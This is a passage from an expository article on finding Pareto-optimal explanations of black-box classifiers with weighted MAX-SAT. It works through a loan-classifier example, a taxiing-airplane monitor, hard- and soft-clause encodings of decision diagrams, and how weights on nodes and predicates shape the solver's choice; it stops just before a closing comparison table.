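# Weighted MAX-SAT as a tool for finding an initial explanation of a classifier

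## Explaining a classifier with a smaller model, and what weighted MAX-SAT is

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a loan application or a camera image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and even an expert with access to the whole program usually cannot tell why it rejected a particular application. One way to explain such a classifier is to build a much smaller model that returns mostly the same labels and that a person can read in full. Weighted MAX-SAT, an optimisation problem in propositional logic, offers a systematic way to find this smaller model. A user writes logical clauses that specify what an explanation may look like and what makes one better than another, and a general-purpose program called a solver returns the best one.

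### Fitting a small model to a classifier's answers

The method needs little access to the classifier. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, treat it as a black box: they can give it an input and observe the label, but they use nothing of its inside and do not have the data on which somebody trained it. An input together with the label that came back is a sample. An explanation is a small readable model that imitates the classifier, and it comes from a class of models that the user fixes in advance. Its correctness is the share of samples on which it gives the classifier's label:

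correctness = (samples on which explanation and classifier agree) / (all samples)

A user who cares more about some samples than others can use a weighted share instead of a plain one. Researchers also call the explanation an "interpretation" or "surrogate model", and its correctness "fidelity" or "accuracy".

Explaining a classifier with a smaller model predates the use of logic solvers. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm (1996), which *Concept Tree* (2019) builds on, queries a black box and fits a decision tree to the answers. Later methods of this kind often grow the tree greedily, choosing the best next test at each step without revisiting earlier choices. A MAX-SAT solver that runs to completion instead proves that no permitted model scores higher than the one it returns.

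Explaining a classifier is technically close to ordinary training. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that exact methods for learning decision trees and rule lists carry over directly once the classifier's outputs replace the true labels. Unlike a model trained on the true labels, an explanation should repeat the classifier's errors, because they are part of the behaviour being explained.

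The two kinds of score can therefore differ widely. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a decision tree from a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on a prostate cancer data set of 97 samples. The forest had an F1 score of 0.749 against the true labels, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The extracted tree scored 0.900 against the forest's own labels. The 0.900 measures how closely the tree matches a middling classifier, not how well the tree detects cancer.

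The user can also choose how many samples to draw and from where, because the classifier can label any input, whereas true labels are available only where someone has collected them.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who works on interpretable models, has objected to approximate explanations in general because, in Vidal and Ferry's summary of her 2019 argument, they add a layer of opacity and potential error. The objection has force, since an explanation with a correctness of 0.90 gives the wrong label on one sample in ten, and a reader who has only the explanation cannot tell which one. Some models do have exact alternatives. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to compile a forest into the smallest single decision tree that computes the same function. But their algorithm needs the forest's internal structure, and the smallest exact tree may still be too large to read. For a classifier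 that one can only query, approximate agreement with a stated correctness is usually the best one can get.

### Why correctness and simplicity pull apart

A small model can make only a few distinctions. A neural network often computes a function that has no simple description, so removing tests from an explanation tends to make it agree less with the classifier.

Torfah and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an airplane that uses a camera to taxi along a runway and should stay within 2.5 metres of the centreline. A monitoring module uses the time of day, the clouds and the plane's initial position to classify the camera-based estimate of the distance to the centreline as trustworthy ("no alert") or not ("alert"). This monitor is the classifier to explain. It is itself a decision tree, trained on data from 200 simulated runs, but it has more than 800 nodes, so showing the whole tree would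 help a reader very little.

The explanations in this case are decision diagrams. Each node applies a predicate, which is a test with two or more outcomes, and each outcome leads to a later node or to a label. The predicate for the plane's initial position, for example, has four outcomes: less than 0.5 metres from the centreline, 0.5 to 2.5 metres, 2.5 to 3.5 metres, and farther out. A decision diagram works like a decision tree, except that several branches may lead to the same node.

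Every diagram also receives a simplicity score between 0 and 1, which the paper calls the explainability measure. The score rewards unused nodes and the use of predicates that the user prefers; in their conference slides, Torfah and colleagues gave time of day a weight of 4, initial position 2, and clouds 1. Three of the diagrams that they found for the monitor have these scores:

| Diagram | Correctness | Simplicity score |
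|---|---|---|
| Simplest of the three | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Most correct of the three | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| In between | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The middle diagram amounts to a short rule: trust the camera in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any hour if it starts within 0.5 metres. It scores 0.04 lower on correctness than the most correct diagram, but 0.18 higher on simplicity. The simplest diagram scores only another 0.06 higher on simplicity, and 0.29 lower on correctness. Most users would probably choose the middle diagram, but only by comparing all three can they see that simplifying further loses much more correctness than it gains in simplicity.

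The simplicity score reflects preferences about a diagram's form, and Torfah and colleagues describe such measures as approximations of what a user subjectively wants. A diagram that scores 0.95 is not necessarily easier for people to understand than one that scores 0.89. Finding out requires testing people, as Bastani and colleagues did when they asked 46 graduate students questions about trees extracted by their method. They found the trees at least as interpretable as rule lists and decision sets.

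None of the three diagrams is better than another on both scores. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual terms for comparing them. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on both correctness and simplicity and better on at least one of them. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other explanation in the class dominates it. A diagram with scores of 0.88 and 0.85 would not be Pareto-optimal, because the middle diagram scores higher on both. Pareto-optimality depends on the permitted class of models and on the samples, so with a larger class or new samples, another explanation could dominate all three.

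### Clauses, weights and cost

Using a solver requires stating the search in propositional logic. A Boolean variable is either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or", as in (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z), and is true if at least one of its literals is true. An assignment gives every variable a value. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause in a given list true.

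MAX-SAT is the corresponding optimisation problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. In practical modelling, some conditions are indispensable and others are only desirable, so the version used here, which many papers call weighted partial MaxSAT, divides the clauses into hard and soft. A solution must satisfy every hard clause but may break soft clauses, each of which has a positive weight chosen by the user. The solver looks for a solution that minimises the total weight of the broken soft clauses. This is the same as maximising the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses, since the weights of all soft clauses add up to a fixed total.

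A formula with three variables is small enough to solve by hand. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) gives one with two hard clauses, (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (¬x₂ ∨ x₃), and two soft clauses, (¬x₁) and (¬x₃). Let the soft clauses have weights 1 and 3, as in an example in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026). There are eight assignments. The first hard clause rules out the two in which x₁ and x₂ are both false. The second rules out the two in which x₂ is true and x₃ false. Four remain:

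| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Broken soft clauses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (¬x₁) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (¬x₃) | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | both | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | both | 4 |

The first row is the optimum. No assignment reaches a cost of 0, because keeping x₁ false forces x₂ to be true, which forces x₃ to be true. The weights determine which of the two soft clauses the optimum violates. If the weights were equal, the first two rows would tie, and if they were swapped, the second row would be the optimum.

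Hard clauses must rule out every invalid assignment, because the optimal solution may otherwise be one of them. *Algorithms for Maximum Satisfiability with Applications to AI* (Bacchus and Järvisalo, 2016) shows this with a shortest path through a grid. Each open square has a variable, which is true if the path visits the square. Hard clauses require visits to the start and the goal, and a soft clause of weight 1 for every other square favours leaving it out. With only these clauses, the optimal solution visits only the start and the goal. More hard clauses are needed to give the start and the goal exactly one visited neighbour each, and every other visited square exactly two. A longer route with 14 visited squares then violates soft clauses with a total weight of 12, and the shortest route, with 8 visited squares, violates a total weight of 6. Similarly, hard clauses must ensure that an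 assignment is a well-formed decision diagram before soft clauses can usefully reward agreement and simplicity.

Weighted MAX-SAT is hard in the worst case. Bacchus and Järvisalo note that even deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least k clauses is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Vidal and Ferry stress that this does not by itself make practical instances infeasible to solve.

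### A loan classifier with twenty samples

The steps from samples to explanation are easiest to follow on a case that one can check by hand. Suppose that a bank's classifier approves a loan only if the applicant's income is steady (A), the applicant has missed no payment (B) and the applicant's debt is low (C). An auditor who does not know this rule sends in twenty applications and records the answers:

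| Steady income (A) | No missed payment (B) | Low debt (C) | Samples | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | deny |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | deny |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | deny |
| no | no | no | 6 | deny |

The auditor permits decision diagrams with one, two or three test nodes, where each node tests A, B or C and the labels are "approve" and "deny". A diagram with three nodes can test A, B and C and agree with all 20 samples. A diagram with two nodes can approve everyone who passes A and B. It is wrong about the three applicants with too much debt, so it agrees with 17 of the 20 samples, a correctness of 0.85. Any other pair of tests gives the same correctness.

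With a single node the result is odd. Approving everyone who passes A agrees with only 14 samples. A node whose two branches both lead to "deny" agrees with 15, a correctness of 0.75, although such a diagram contains no hint of what gets a loan approved. Correctness flatters an explanation of this kind whenever one label is much more common than the other. The same count would mislead a greedy method that kept a test only if it raised correctness at once: no first test improves on denying everybody, so the method would never reach the second. (Greedy tree learners generally score their tests differently. Bastani and colleagues use Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are, and it does register progress here.)

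The table also has no applicant who passes exactly one test, so a diagram can misclassify such people without lowering its correctness.

Given these samples, a set of hard clauses and a choice of weights, the solver returns one diagram. This is the initial explanation, meaning the first candidate. Torfah and colleagues prove that the solution of their weighted MAX-SAT problem is already Pareto-optimal for the samples. The auditor may accept the diagram or use it to start a search for others that trade simplicity for correctness or the reverse. Torfah and colleagues note that the user can steer this search one explanation at a time. For example, an auditor who first received the two-node diagram on A and B might ask for a more correct one and find that a third test recovers the three lost samples.

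## Encoding the possible explanations as hard clauses

A MAX-SAT solver only assigns true or false to variables, so the user has to encode a decision diagram as a list of such values before the solver can search for one. Torfah and colleagues give an encoding for diagrams with at most k test nodes, where the user chooses k, the predicates and the labels in advance. Its hard clauses ensure that every solution describes a complete diagram and shows on which samples that diagram agrees with the classifier. The auditor's loan example, with k = 3, is small enough to write out much of the encoding.

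### The variables that describe a diagram

The nodes are numbered from 1 to k, and every input starts at node 1, the root. For each node i and predicate p, the variable test(i,p) is true if node i applies p. The loan example has three nodes and the predicates A (steady income), B (no missed payment) and C (low debt), so it has 9 of these variables.

Every node must apply exactly one predicate. Shati, Cohen and McIlraith (2021), in *SAT-Based Approach for Learning Optimal Decision Trees with Non-Binary Features*, write such a condition directly as clauses. One clause requires at least one predicate, and a further clause for each pair forbids having both. For node 1 this gives:

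```
test(1,A) ∨ test(1,B) ∨ test(1,C)
¬test(1,A) ∨ ¬test(1,B)
¬test(1,A) ∨ ¬test(1,C)
¬test(1,B) ∨ ¬test(1,C)
```

A variable edge(i,c,j) is true if outcome c at node i leads to j, which is either a later node or a label. Each outcome must lead to exactly one place. In the loan example, node 1 can send each of its two outcomes to node 2, node 3, "approve" or "deny", which takes 8 variables. Node 2 has three possible destinations and needs 6 variables, and node 3 has only the two labels and needs 4. The total is 18. (A general formula in the appendix of Joshi and colleagues, who reuse this encoding, would give 12, because it undercounts the edges to labels.)

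Edges lead only to nodes with higher numbers, so an input never returns to a node and reaches a label after at most k tests. This rule excludes no useful diagram, since the nodes of any diagram without cycles can be numbered this way.

Predicates can have different numbers of outcomes. For the airplane monitor, the cloud predicate has six outcomes, the initial position has four, and the time of day has three. Each node therefore has edge variables for six outcomes. If a node applies the time predicate, hard clauses set all edge variables for the three unused outcomes to false.

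In the loan example, all predicates have the same two outcomes, and 38 clauses suffice for the shape of the diagram, 12 for the predicates and 26 for the edges. They permit 15,552 of the roughly 134 million assignments to the 27 variables. Many of these assignments describe the same diagram. For example, the two-node diagram that tests A and then B appears 39 times, because it may use nodes 1 and 2 or nodes 1 and 3, and the unused node may have any predicate and any permitted edges.

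The solver chooses the tests and the connections between them at the same time. *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* (2022) gives this joint choice as one reason decision diagrams have been less common than trees in machine learning. The paper uses integer programming instead of MAX-SAT and reports that finding an optimal diagram took about as much computation as finding an optimal tree.

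Torfah and colleagues state that a predicate may appear on several nodes but only once along any path. The formulas in their appendix contain no clause that enforces the once-per-path limit. The omission is harmless for trees because, as Joshi and colleagues explain, an input that reaches the same test twice gets the same outcome both times, so one can delete the second test and connect its relevant branch directly. In a diagram, however, inputs with different outcomes on a predicate A may meet at a shared node and separate again at a second test of A. Removing that second test may then require copying the nodes in between.

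### When a sample ends at the classifier's label

The match variables connect diagrams to samples. The variable match(i,s) is true if sample s, starting at node i, ends at the label that the classifier gave it. Three nodes and five distinct inputs make 15 match variables in the loan example. For a label ℓ, match(ℓ,s) is a constant: true if ℓ is the classifier's label for s, and false otherwise. For a node i, Torfah and colleagues define it by this formula:

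```
match(i,s) ↔ ⋁ over p and c of
             [ test(i,p) ∧ out(s,p,c) ∧ ⋀ over j of (edge(i,c,j) → match(j,s)) ]
```

Here ↔ means "exactly when" and → means "if ... then". The symbol ⋁ puts "or" between the brackets for every predicate p and outcome c, and ⋀ puts "and" between the conditions for every later node or label j. The entry out(s,p,c) is true if sample s has outcome c on predicate p.

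In words, a sample starting at node i ends at the right label exactly when node i applies some predicate and the sample's outcome on it leads to a place from which the sample ends at the right label. The condition covers every possible destination j, but only one of the edges is true. For the others, the "if" part is false, so the condition holds.

The definition is recursive, but it refers only to later nodes. Node k leads only to labels, so its match values can be determined directly, then those of node k − 1, and so on back to the root. match(1,s) shows whether the whole diagram agrees with the classifier on s.

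Take the applicants with a steady income, no missed payment and too much debt, whom the bank's classifier rejected. Call this input s. It has the outcome "yes" on A and B and "no" on C. An edge to "deny" always satisfies its condition and drops out of the formula, while an edge to "approve" never does, so its condition becomes a requirement that the edge be absent. The three formulas for s are:

```
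match(3,s) ↔ (test(3,A) ∧ ¬edge(3,yes,approve))
           ∨ (test(3,B) ∧ ¬edge(3,yes,approve))
           ∨ (test(3,C) ∧ ¬edge(3,no,approve))

match(2,s) ↔ (test(2,A) ∧ (edge(2,yes,3) → match(3,s)) ∧ ¬edge(2,yes,approve))
           ∨ (test(2,B) ∧ (edge(2,yes,3) → match(3,s)) ∧ ¬edge(2,yes,approve))
           ∨ (test(2,C) ∧ (edge(2,no,3) → match(3,s)) ∧ ¬edge(2,no,approve))

match(1,s) ↔ (test(1,A) ∧ (edge(1,yes,2) → match(2,s))
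                        ∧ (edge(1,yes,3) → match(3,s)) ∧ ¬edge(1,yes,approve))
           ∨ (test(1,B) ∧ (edge(1,yes,2) → match(2,s))
                        ∧ (edge(1,yes,3) → match(3,s)) ∧ ¬edge(1,yes,approve))
           ∨ (test(1,C) ∧ (edge(1,no,2) → match(2,s))
                        ∧ (edge(1,no,3) → match(3,s)) ∧ ¬edge(1,no,approve))
```

One diagram tests A, B and C in turn, approves an applicant who passes all three and denies everyone else. Node 3 applies C and sends "no" to "deny", so edge(3,no,approve) is false and match(3,s) is true. Node 2 applies B and sends "yes" to node 3, so match(2,s) is true. Node 1 applies A and sends "yes" to node 2, so match(1,s) is also true, and the diagram agrees with the classifier on these applicants.

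In the two-node diagram, node 2 applies B and sends "yes" straight to "approve". This correctly makes match(2,s), and therefore match(1,s), false for the three samples that the diagram gets wrong.

The match formulas rule out no diagram, because they only define the values of the match variables for a given diagram. Torfah and colleagues note that the shape conditions and match formulas can always be satisfied together. Only the soft clauses encode agreement with the classifier, by rewarding assignments that make match(1,s) true.

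Shati and colleagues do not need this recursion because they fix the shape of the tree in advance, usually as a complete tree of a given depth. The nodes above each leaf are therefore known, and ordinary clauses can encode that a sample reaches the leaf if it takes the branch towards it at each of those nodes. In Torfah and colleagues' encoding, the solver determines where every edge leads, so the nodes on a path are not known beforehand.

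### Marking the nodes in use

The number k is only an upper limit. A solution may describe a smaller diagram, but the nodes left over still carry a predicate and edges, because the shape clauses apply to all k nodes. The encoding therefore needs variables that tell used nodes from unused ones. The variable reach(i) is true if some path leads from the root to node i:

```
reach(1)
reach(2) ↔ (edge(1,yes,2) ∧ reach(1)) ∨ (edge(1,no,2) ∧ reach(1))
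reach(3) ↔ (edge(1,yes,3) ∧ reach(1)) ∨ (edge(1,no,3) ∧ reach(1))
         ∨ (edge(2,yes,3) ∧ reach(2)) ∨ (edge(2,no,3) ∧ reach(2))
```

The root always counts as used, and any other node counts as used if an edge from a used node leads to it. Even the diagram that denies everybody therefore has one used node. Soft clauses on the variables that mark used nodes can then reward small diagrams.

A branch can be reachable even if no sample follows it. Suppose that a diagram tests A, then tests B for applicants who fail A, and C for those who fail both. Since the auditor's table has no applicant who passes only C, the label on that last branch affects no match variable at the root, and the solver can choose it arbitrarily. The finished diagram would still appear to show how the bank treats such people. *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths* (Janota and Morgado, 2020)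 prevents this in its encoding with a clause for each path that requires it to match at least one sample. The encoding by Torfah and colleagues has no such condition, so a user should count the samples on each branch of the result.

### Restricting diagrams to trees

For decision trees, Joshi and colleagues also require that at most one edge lead to any node, though any number of edges may lead to the same label. For node 3 in the loan example, at most one of edge(1,yes,3), edge(1,no,3), edge(2,yes,3) and edge(2,no,3) can be true. This takes six clauses, one for each pair of edges, and one more clause covers node 2.

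A tree may need more nodes than a diagram for the same rule. Suppose a bank approves anyone who passes at least two of the three tests. A diagram can do this with four nodes. It tests A, then B on each side, and sends everyone with exactly one pass so far to a single shared test of C. A tree needs a separate test of C on each side, so it has five nodes. With k = 4, the rule can be expressed as a diagram but not as a tree.

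### Turning the formulas into clauses

Most of these conditions are not yet clauses, because they mix "and", "or" and "exactly when". One way to convert them is to apply the ordinary laws of logic. For example, r ∨ (p ∧ q) is equivalent to the two clauses (r ∨ p) and (r ∨ q). But as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, this can make a formula exponentially longer. An "or" of n brackets, each joining two parts with "and", produces 2ⁿ clauses before simplification, since each clause takes one part from every bracket.

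Torfah and colleagues use the Tseitin transformation instead, which introduces a new variable for each part of a formula and adds clauses that make the variable true exactly when that part is true. *A Family of Encodings for Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT* (2011) lists the clauses for each logical connective. For z ↔ (x ∧ y), they are (¬z ∨ x), (¬z ∨ y), and (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y). For z ↔ (x ∨ y), they are (¬z ∨ x ∨ y), (z ∨ ¬x), and (z ∨ ¬y).

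The formula for match(3,s) has three brackets, and the transformation gives each a new variable: p, q and r. The complete conversion is:

| Part of the formula | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p ↔ test(3,A) ∧ ¬edge(3,yes,approve) | (¬p ∨ test(3,A)), (¬p ∨ ¬edge(3,yes,approve)), (p ∨ ¬test(3,A) ∨ edge(3,yes,approve)) |
| q ↔ test(3,B) ∧ ¬edge(3,yes,approve) | (¬q ∨ test(3,B)), (¬q ∨ ¬edge(3,yes,approve)), (q ∨ ¬test(3,B) ∨ edge(3,yes,approve)) |
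| r ↔ test(3,C) ∧ ¬edge(3,no,approve) | (¬r ∨ test(3,C)), (¬r ∨ ¬edge(3,no,approve)), (r ∨ ¬test(3,C) ∨ edge(3,no,approve)) |
| match(3,s) ↔ p ∨ q ∨ r | (¬match(3,s) ∨ p ∨ q ∨ r), (match(3,s) ∨ ¬p), (match(3,s) ∨ ¬q), (match(3,s) ∨ ¬r) |

In the three-node diagram, test(3,C) is true and edge(3,no,approve) is false. The last clause for r therefore holds only if r is true, and the clause (match(3,s) ∨ ¬r) then forces match(3,s) to be true. The clauses alone give the same result as before.

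The Tseitin transformation produces 13 clauses here and direct rewriting would produce 11, so the new variables do not reduce the clause count for a formula this small. With n brackets of this form, however, the Tseitin transformation needs 4n + 1 clauses, while direct rewriting needs 2ⁿ + n. For ten brackets, that is 41 clauses instead of 1,034.

The new formula is not strictly equivalent to the old one because it contains additional variables. *On CNF Conversion for SAT and SMT Enumeration* (2023) states that an assignment to the original variables satisfies the old formula exactly when it can be extended to the new variables in a way that satisfies the new formula. A user can therefore ignore p, q and r when reading the diagram off a solution. The new variables do not affect the cost, since the soft clauses contain only original variables.

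The same paper describes a variant by Plaisted and Greenbaum that keeps only the clauses for the direction of implication that the formula needs for each part. For match(3,s), it would be enough to require that the diagram agrees with the classifier whenever the match variable is true, which takes 7 clauses instead of 13. The solver could then leave a match variable false even when the two agree, but the solution would lose the reward for that sample, so no optimal solution does this. Shati and colleagues encode correctly classified samples in one direction only.

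### How fast the formula grows

Let P be the number of predicates, b the largest number of outcomes, L the number of labels and S the number of samples or distinct inputs. The table below gives the number of variables before the Tseitin transformation. The airplane column uses three predicates, 333 samples and diagrams of size 7, as in one of Torfah and colleagues' experiments.

| Variables | General number | Loan example | Airplane monitor |
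|---|---|---|---|
| test(i,p) | k × P | 9 | 21 |
| edge(i,c,j) | b × (k(k − 1)/2 + k × L) | 18 | 210 |
| match(i,s) | k × S | 15 | 2,331 |
| reach(i) | k | 3 | 7 |

The samples account for most of the formula. Each sample needs k match variables, whose definitions together contain P × (k(k − 1)/2 + k × L) conditions on edges. That is 27 conditions per input for the loans and 105 per sample for the airplane. Doubling the number of samples doubles this part of the formula. Doubling the number of nodes from 7 to 14 multiplies the conditions per sample by 3.4, because every node can lead to every later one. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) reports similar growth for sets of rules, where the formula's size is proportional to the size of the rule set times the number of samples times the number of features.

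Merging samples can limit this growth. Torfah and colleagues create match variables for each sample separately, whereas the loan example treats applications with the same outcomes and label as one input and counts them. The airplane predicates allow only 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 combinations of outcomes, so with two labels there can be at most 144 merged inputs, no matter how many samples the user draws.

The number of possible diagrams grows much faster than the formula. With three yes/no predicates and two labels, going from three nodes to seven raises the number of test and edge variables from 27 to 91, and the number of permitted assignments to them from 15,552 to about 3.6 trillion. The search may therefore be long even when the formula is short. Janota and Morgado found that trees of only nine nodes, leaves included, may be hard for a solver, although just 14 tree shapes of that size exist.

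Janota and Morgado's encoding describes the paths from root to leaf instead of the nodes. A tree with n nodes, including leaves, has (n + 1)/2 such paths, and the conditions on samples apply once per path. The user can also directly limit the tree's depth, the number of tests a person must follow for any one input. Torfah and colleagues limit only the total number of nodes, so their seven nodes may form a single chain of seven tests. However, their encoding covers shared nodes and predicates with more than two outcomes. Janota and Morgado assume yes/no features and two classes, and they require the tree to agree with every sample.

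### Predicates and cut-offs chosen beforehand

The values out(s,p,c) come from applying every predicate to every sample before the solver starts. A predicate can therefore involve any computation without making the formula longer. For instance, the airplane's position predicate uses latitude and longitude to calculate the distance from the centreline. But the solver can only choose among the listed predicates and cannot change their cut-offs.

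Suppose that the bank's classifier counts debt below 20,000 dollars as low, while the auditor's predicate C uses a cut-off of 30,000, and that two of the three applicants rejected for their debt owe 25,000. These two pass A, B and C, like the five approved applicants. Every diagram must give all seven the same label, so none can agree with more than 18 of the 20 samples, a correctness of 0.90. Raising k does not help. The solver would still return an optimal diagram, and nothing in the diagram would show that the cut-off caused the errors.

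An auditor can compute this ceiling without a solver by grouping the samples by their outcomes on all predicates, counting the most common label in each group, adding up these counts and dividing by the number of samples. No diagram over these predicates can have a higher correctness. If the ceiling is low, the list needs other predicates, because adding nodes to the diagram cannot raise it.

The bank loan experiment of Torfah and colleagues has a mismatch of this kind. They trained a neural network on synthetic data in which most applicants aged 18 to 29 were denied, and so were most applicants aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below 6,000 dollars. The explanations' age predicate divides applicants at 35 and 60. If the network learned the pattern in its data, it treats a 25-year-old and a 32-year-old who both earn 7,000 dollars a month differently, but the age and income predicates give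 the same results for both applicants. The remaining predicates, credit score and number of dependents, cannot reliably separate them because the training data contained random values for these two features.

Offering several versions of a predicate lets the solver choose among them. For a classifier that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a formula, Torfah and colleagues derived six predicates from two features by dividing each feature in three ways. Joshi and colleagues instead divide the range of each numeric feature into three equal parts. This requires no judgement from the user, but the division does not depend on where the classifier's answers change. One could also supply a yes/no predicate for every possible cut-off, but a feature with 333 different values would need 332 predicates.

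Shati and colleagues let the solver find the cut-off. For each node and sample, a variable records whether the sample would go left at that node. They sort the samples by each feature and add a clause for each pair of neighbours: if the node tests this feature and the sample with the higher value goes left, the one with the lower value must go left too. Every solution then divides the sorted samples at a single point, and the cut-off is the highest value that goes left. On data with non-binary features, their method was often ten times faster than the best exact methods then available. Shati, Cohen and McIlraith (2023) later studied diagrams with two outcomes per node in *SAT-Based Learning of Compact Binary Decision Diagrams for Classification*, and also obtained better performance when they encoded numeric features directly.

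A user may still prefer fixed predicates, because a division at 35 years or 2.5 metres can have a meaning that a cut-off taken from the samples lacks. Even when the cut-off can be chosen freely, each test uses only one feature. If a classifier compares an applicant's debt with their income, a tree of such tests can only approximate the boundary in steps. Avellaneda's *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with (Max)SAT* addresses this case with tests on weighted sums of several features, which can replace many single-feature tests.

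## Weighing correctness against simplicity with soft clauses

Every well-formed diagram satisfies the hard clauses, including one that denies every loan and one that applies the same test three times. Soft clauses rank these diagrams. In the encoding by Torfah and colleagues, each soft clause is a single literal, and its weight reflects how much the user values one more sample on which the diagram agrees with the classifier, one fewer node, or one use of a preferred predicate.

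### What the clauses reward

The match variable at the root, match(1,s), becomes a soft clause for every sample s. If these clauses each have weight 1, the total weight of the satisfied ones is the number of samples on which the diagram agrees with the classifier, so maximising it maximises correctness. If several samples are merged into one input, the input's weight is the number of samples it represents. The five inputs in the loan example have weights 5, 3, 3, 3 and 6.

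In the loan example, the best single-node diagram denies everybody, but giving some samples higher weights can change that. Suppose the auditor gives each approved application a weight of 3, so that the 5 approvals and the 15 denials carry the same total weight. Denying everybody now scores 15 out of 30, a weighted correctness of 0.50. Approving everyone with a steady income and denying the rest scores 24 out of 30, or 0.80, because it classifies all five approvals and nine of the denials correctly. The best single-node diagram therefore no longer denies everybody, and it gives the reader some information about who gets a loan.

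Some measures of correctness do not fit this scheme. Torfah and colleagues mention recall, precision and the F1 score as possible choices. Recall for approvals is the share of the classifier's approvals that the diagram also approves, so it only needs a weight of 1 on each application the classifier approved and no weight on the others. Precision is the share of the diagram's approvals that match the classifier. Its denominator changes from diagram to diagram, so fixed weights on the match variables cannot express precision or F1, which combines precision and recall.

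To favour small diagrams, the encoding adds a soft clause ¬reach(i) for each node i, which holds if the node is unused. The root, node 1, always counts as used, so its clause always fails, but this adds the same penalty to every diagram and does not affect the ranking. The variable u_i stands for an unused node in the paper's main text and for a used node in its appendix, and an implementation that mixes up the two would reward large diagrams.

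Preferred predicates need one more variable. Let use(i,p) be true if node i is reachable and applies predicate p:

```
use(i,p) ↔ reach(i) ∧ test(i,p)
```

This definition is a hard constraint, and use(i,p) is a soft clause whose weight reflects how much the user likes p. Without the condition reach(i), the solver could assign the user's favourite predicate to every unreachable node and gain weight for tests that never appear in the diagram.

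The loan example has the following soft clauses, leaving out the one for node 1 that always fails:

| Soft clause | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| match(1,s) | 5 | number of samples with input s |
| ¬reach(i) | 2 | w, the reward for an unused node |
| use(i,p) | 9 | r(p), the reward for using predicate p |

For the airplane monitor, with 333 samples, seven nodes and three predicates, there are 333 + 7 + 21 = 361 soft clauses.

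### The price of a node

Let N be the number of samples, k the largest permitted number of nodes and m the number that a diagram uses. If every sample has weight 1, the solver maximises

total = N × correctness + w × (k − m) + sum of r(p) over the used nodes

If we ignore the predicate rewards for now, dividing the objective by N gives correctness + (w/N) × (k − m), which has the same optimum. An additional node therefore improves the objective only if it raises correctness by more than w/N. In the loan example, w = 1 and N = 20, so each additional node must raise correctness by more than 0.05. This means it must increase the number of correct samples by more than one.

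The effect of w depends on the number of samples, N. If the auditor collects 200 applications instead of 20 and keeps w = 1, the penalty per node, as a fraction of N, falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The solver may then add nodes to fit a handful of applications, although the auditor's preference for short diagrams has not changed. To keep this fraction constant, the auditor has to raise w in proportion to N. For example, to keep it at 0.02, w should be 6.66 for the 333 airplane samples and 11.1 for the larger set of 555 that Torfah and colleagues also used.

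In their appendix, each sample has weight 1, while the weights for simplicity add up to 1. If a user combined these weights without rescaling, one more matching sample would outweigh any possible gain in simplicity, so the solver would return a diagram with the highest achievable correctness and use simplicity only to break ties. To balance the two scores as shares between 0 and 1, the user can give each sample a weight of 1/N.

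### When preferred predicates lengthen the diagram

A preferred predicate earns its reward every time it is used, so the solver can increase the total by adding nodes that do nothing. Suppose the auditor finds steady income (A) the easiest test to explain and gives it a weight of 4, while B, C and each unused node get a weight of 1. The table compares four diagrams. In the last one, every node tests A, both outcomes of each node lead to the next, and the final node denies everybody. The last column shows the total if an unused node earns 5 instead of 1.

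| Diagram | Samples matched | Unused nodes | Predicate rewards | Total, unused node = 1 | Total, unused node = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, deny everybody | 15 | 2 | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| A, then B | 17 | 1 | 5 | 23 | 27 |
| A, B and C | 20 | 0 | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| A three times, deny everybody | 15 | 0 | 12 | 27 | 27 |

With a reward of 1 per unused node, the optimal diagram tests for steady income three times but rejects everyone regardless of the results. It scores higher than the diagram that reproduces the bank's rule exactly, because a useless node on A adds 4 to the score, whereas leaving it out adds only 1.

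Torfah and colleagues ask only that the weights for unused nodes be positive, which does not exclude this outcome. Joshi and colleagues close the gap in their 2025 version of the simplicity score:

simplicity = (B − m)(W + 1) + sum of the weights of the predicates on the used nodes

Here B is the limit on the number of nodes, called k above, and W is the highest weight of any predicate. Each unused node adds W + 1 points of simplicity, so using it for another test always loses at least 1 point. With the auditor's weights, W + 1 is 5, which gives the last column of the table, and needlessly repeating A no longer increases simplicity.

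However, the optimum is now the single node that denies everybody, because the simplicity weights have become large compared with the 20 samples. If the auditor raises the weight of each sample to 2, the four totals become 44, 44, 46 and 42, and the exact three-node diagram becomes the optimum. The formula sets the weights of nodes and predicates relative to each other, but the user must still choose how to weight both relative to samples.

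The formula amounts to a price list. A used node with a predicate of weight r forgoes W + 1 points and earns back r, so it costs W + 1 − r. For the airplane monitor, Joshi and colleagues use weights of 4 for time of day, 3 for initial position and 1 for clouds. A node then costs 1 point for time, 2 for position and 4 for clouds. With at most five nodes, the score starts from 25, and some small trees compare as follows:

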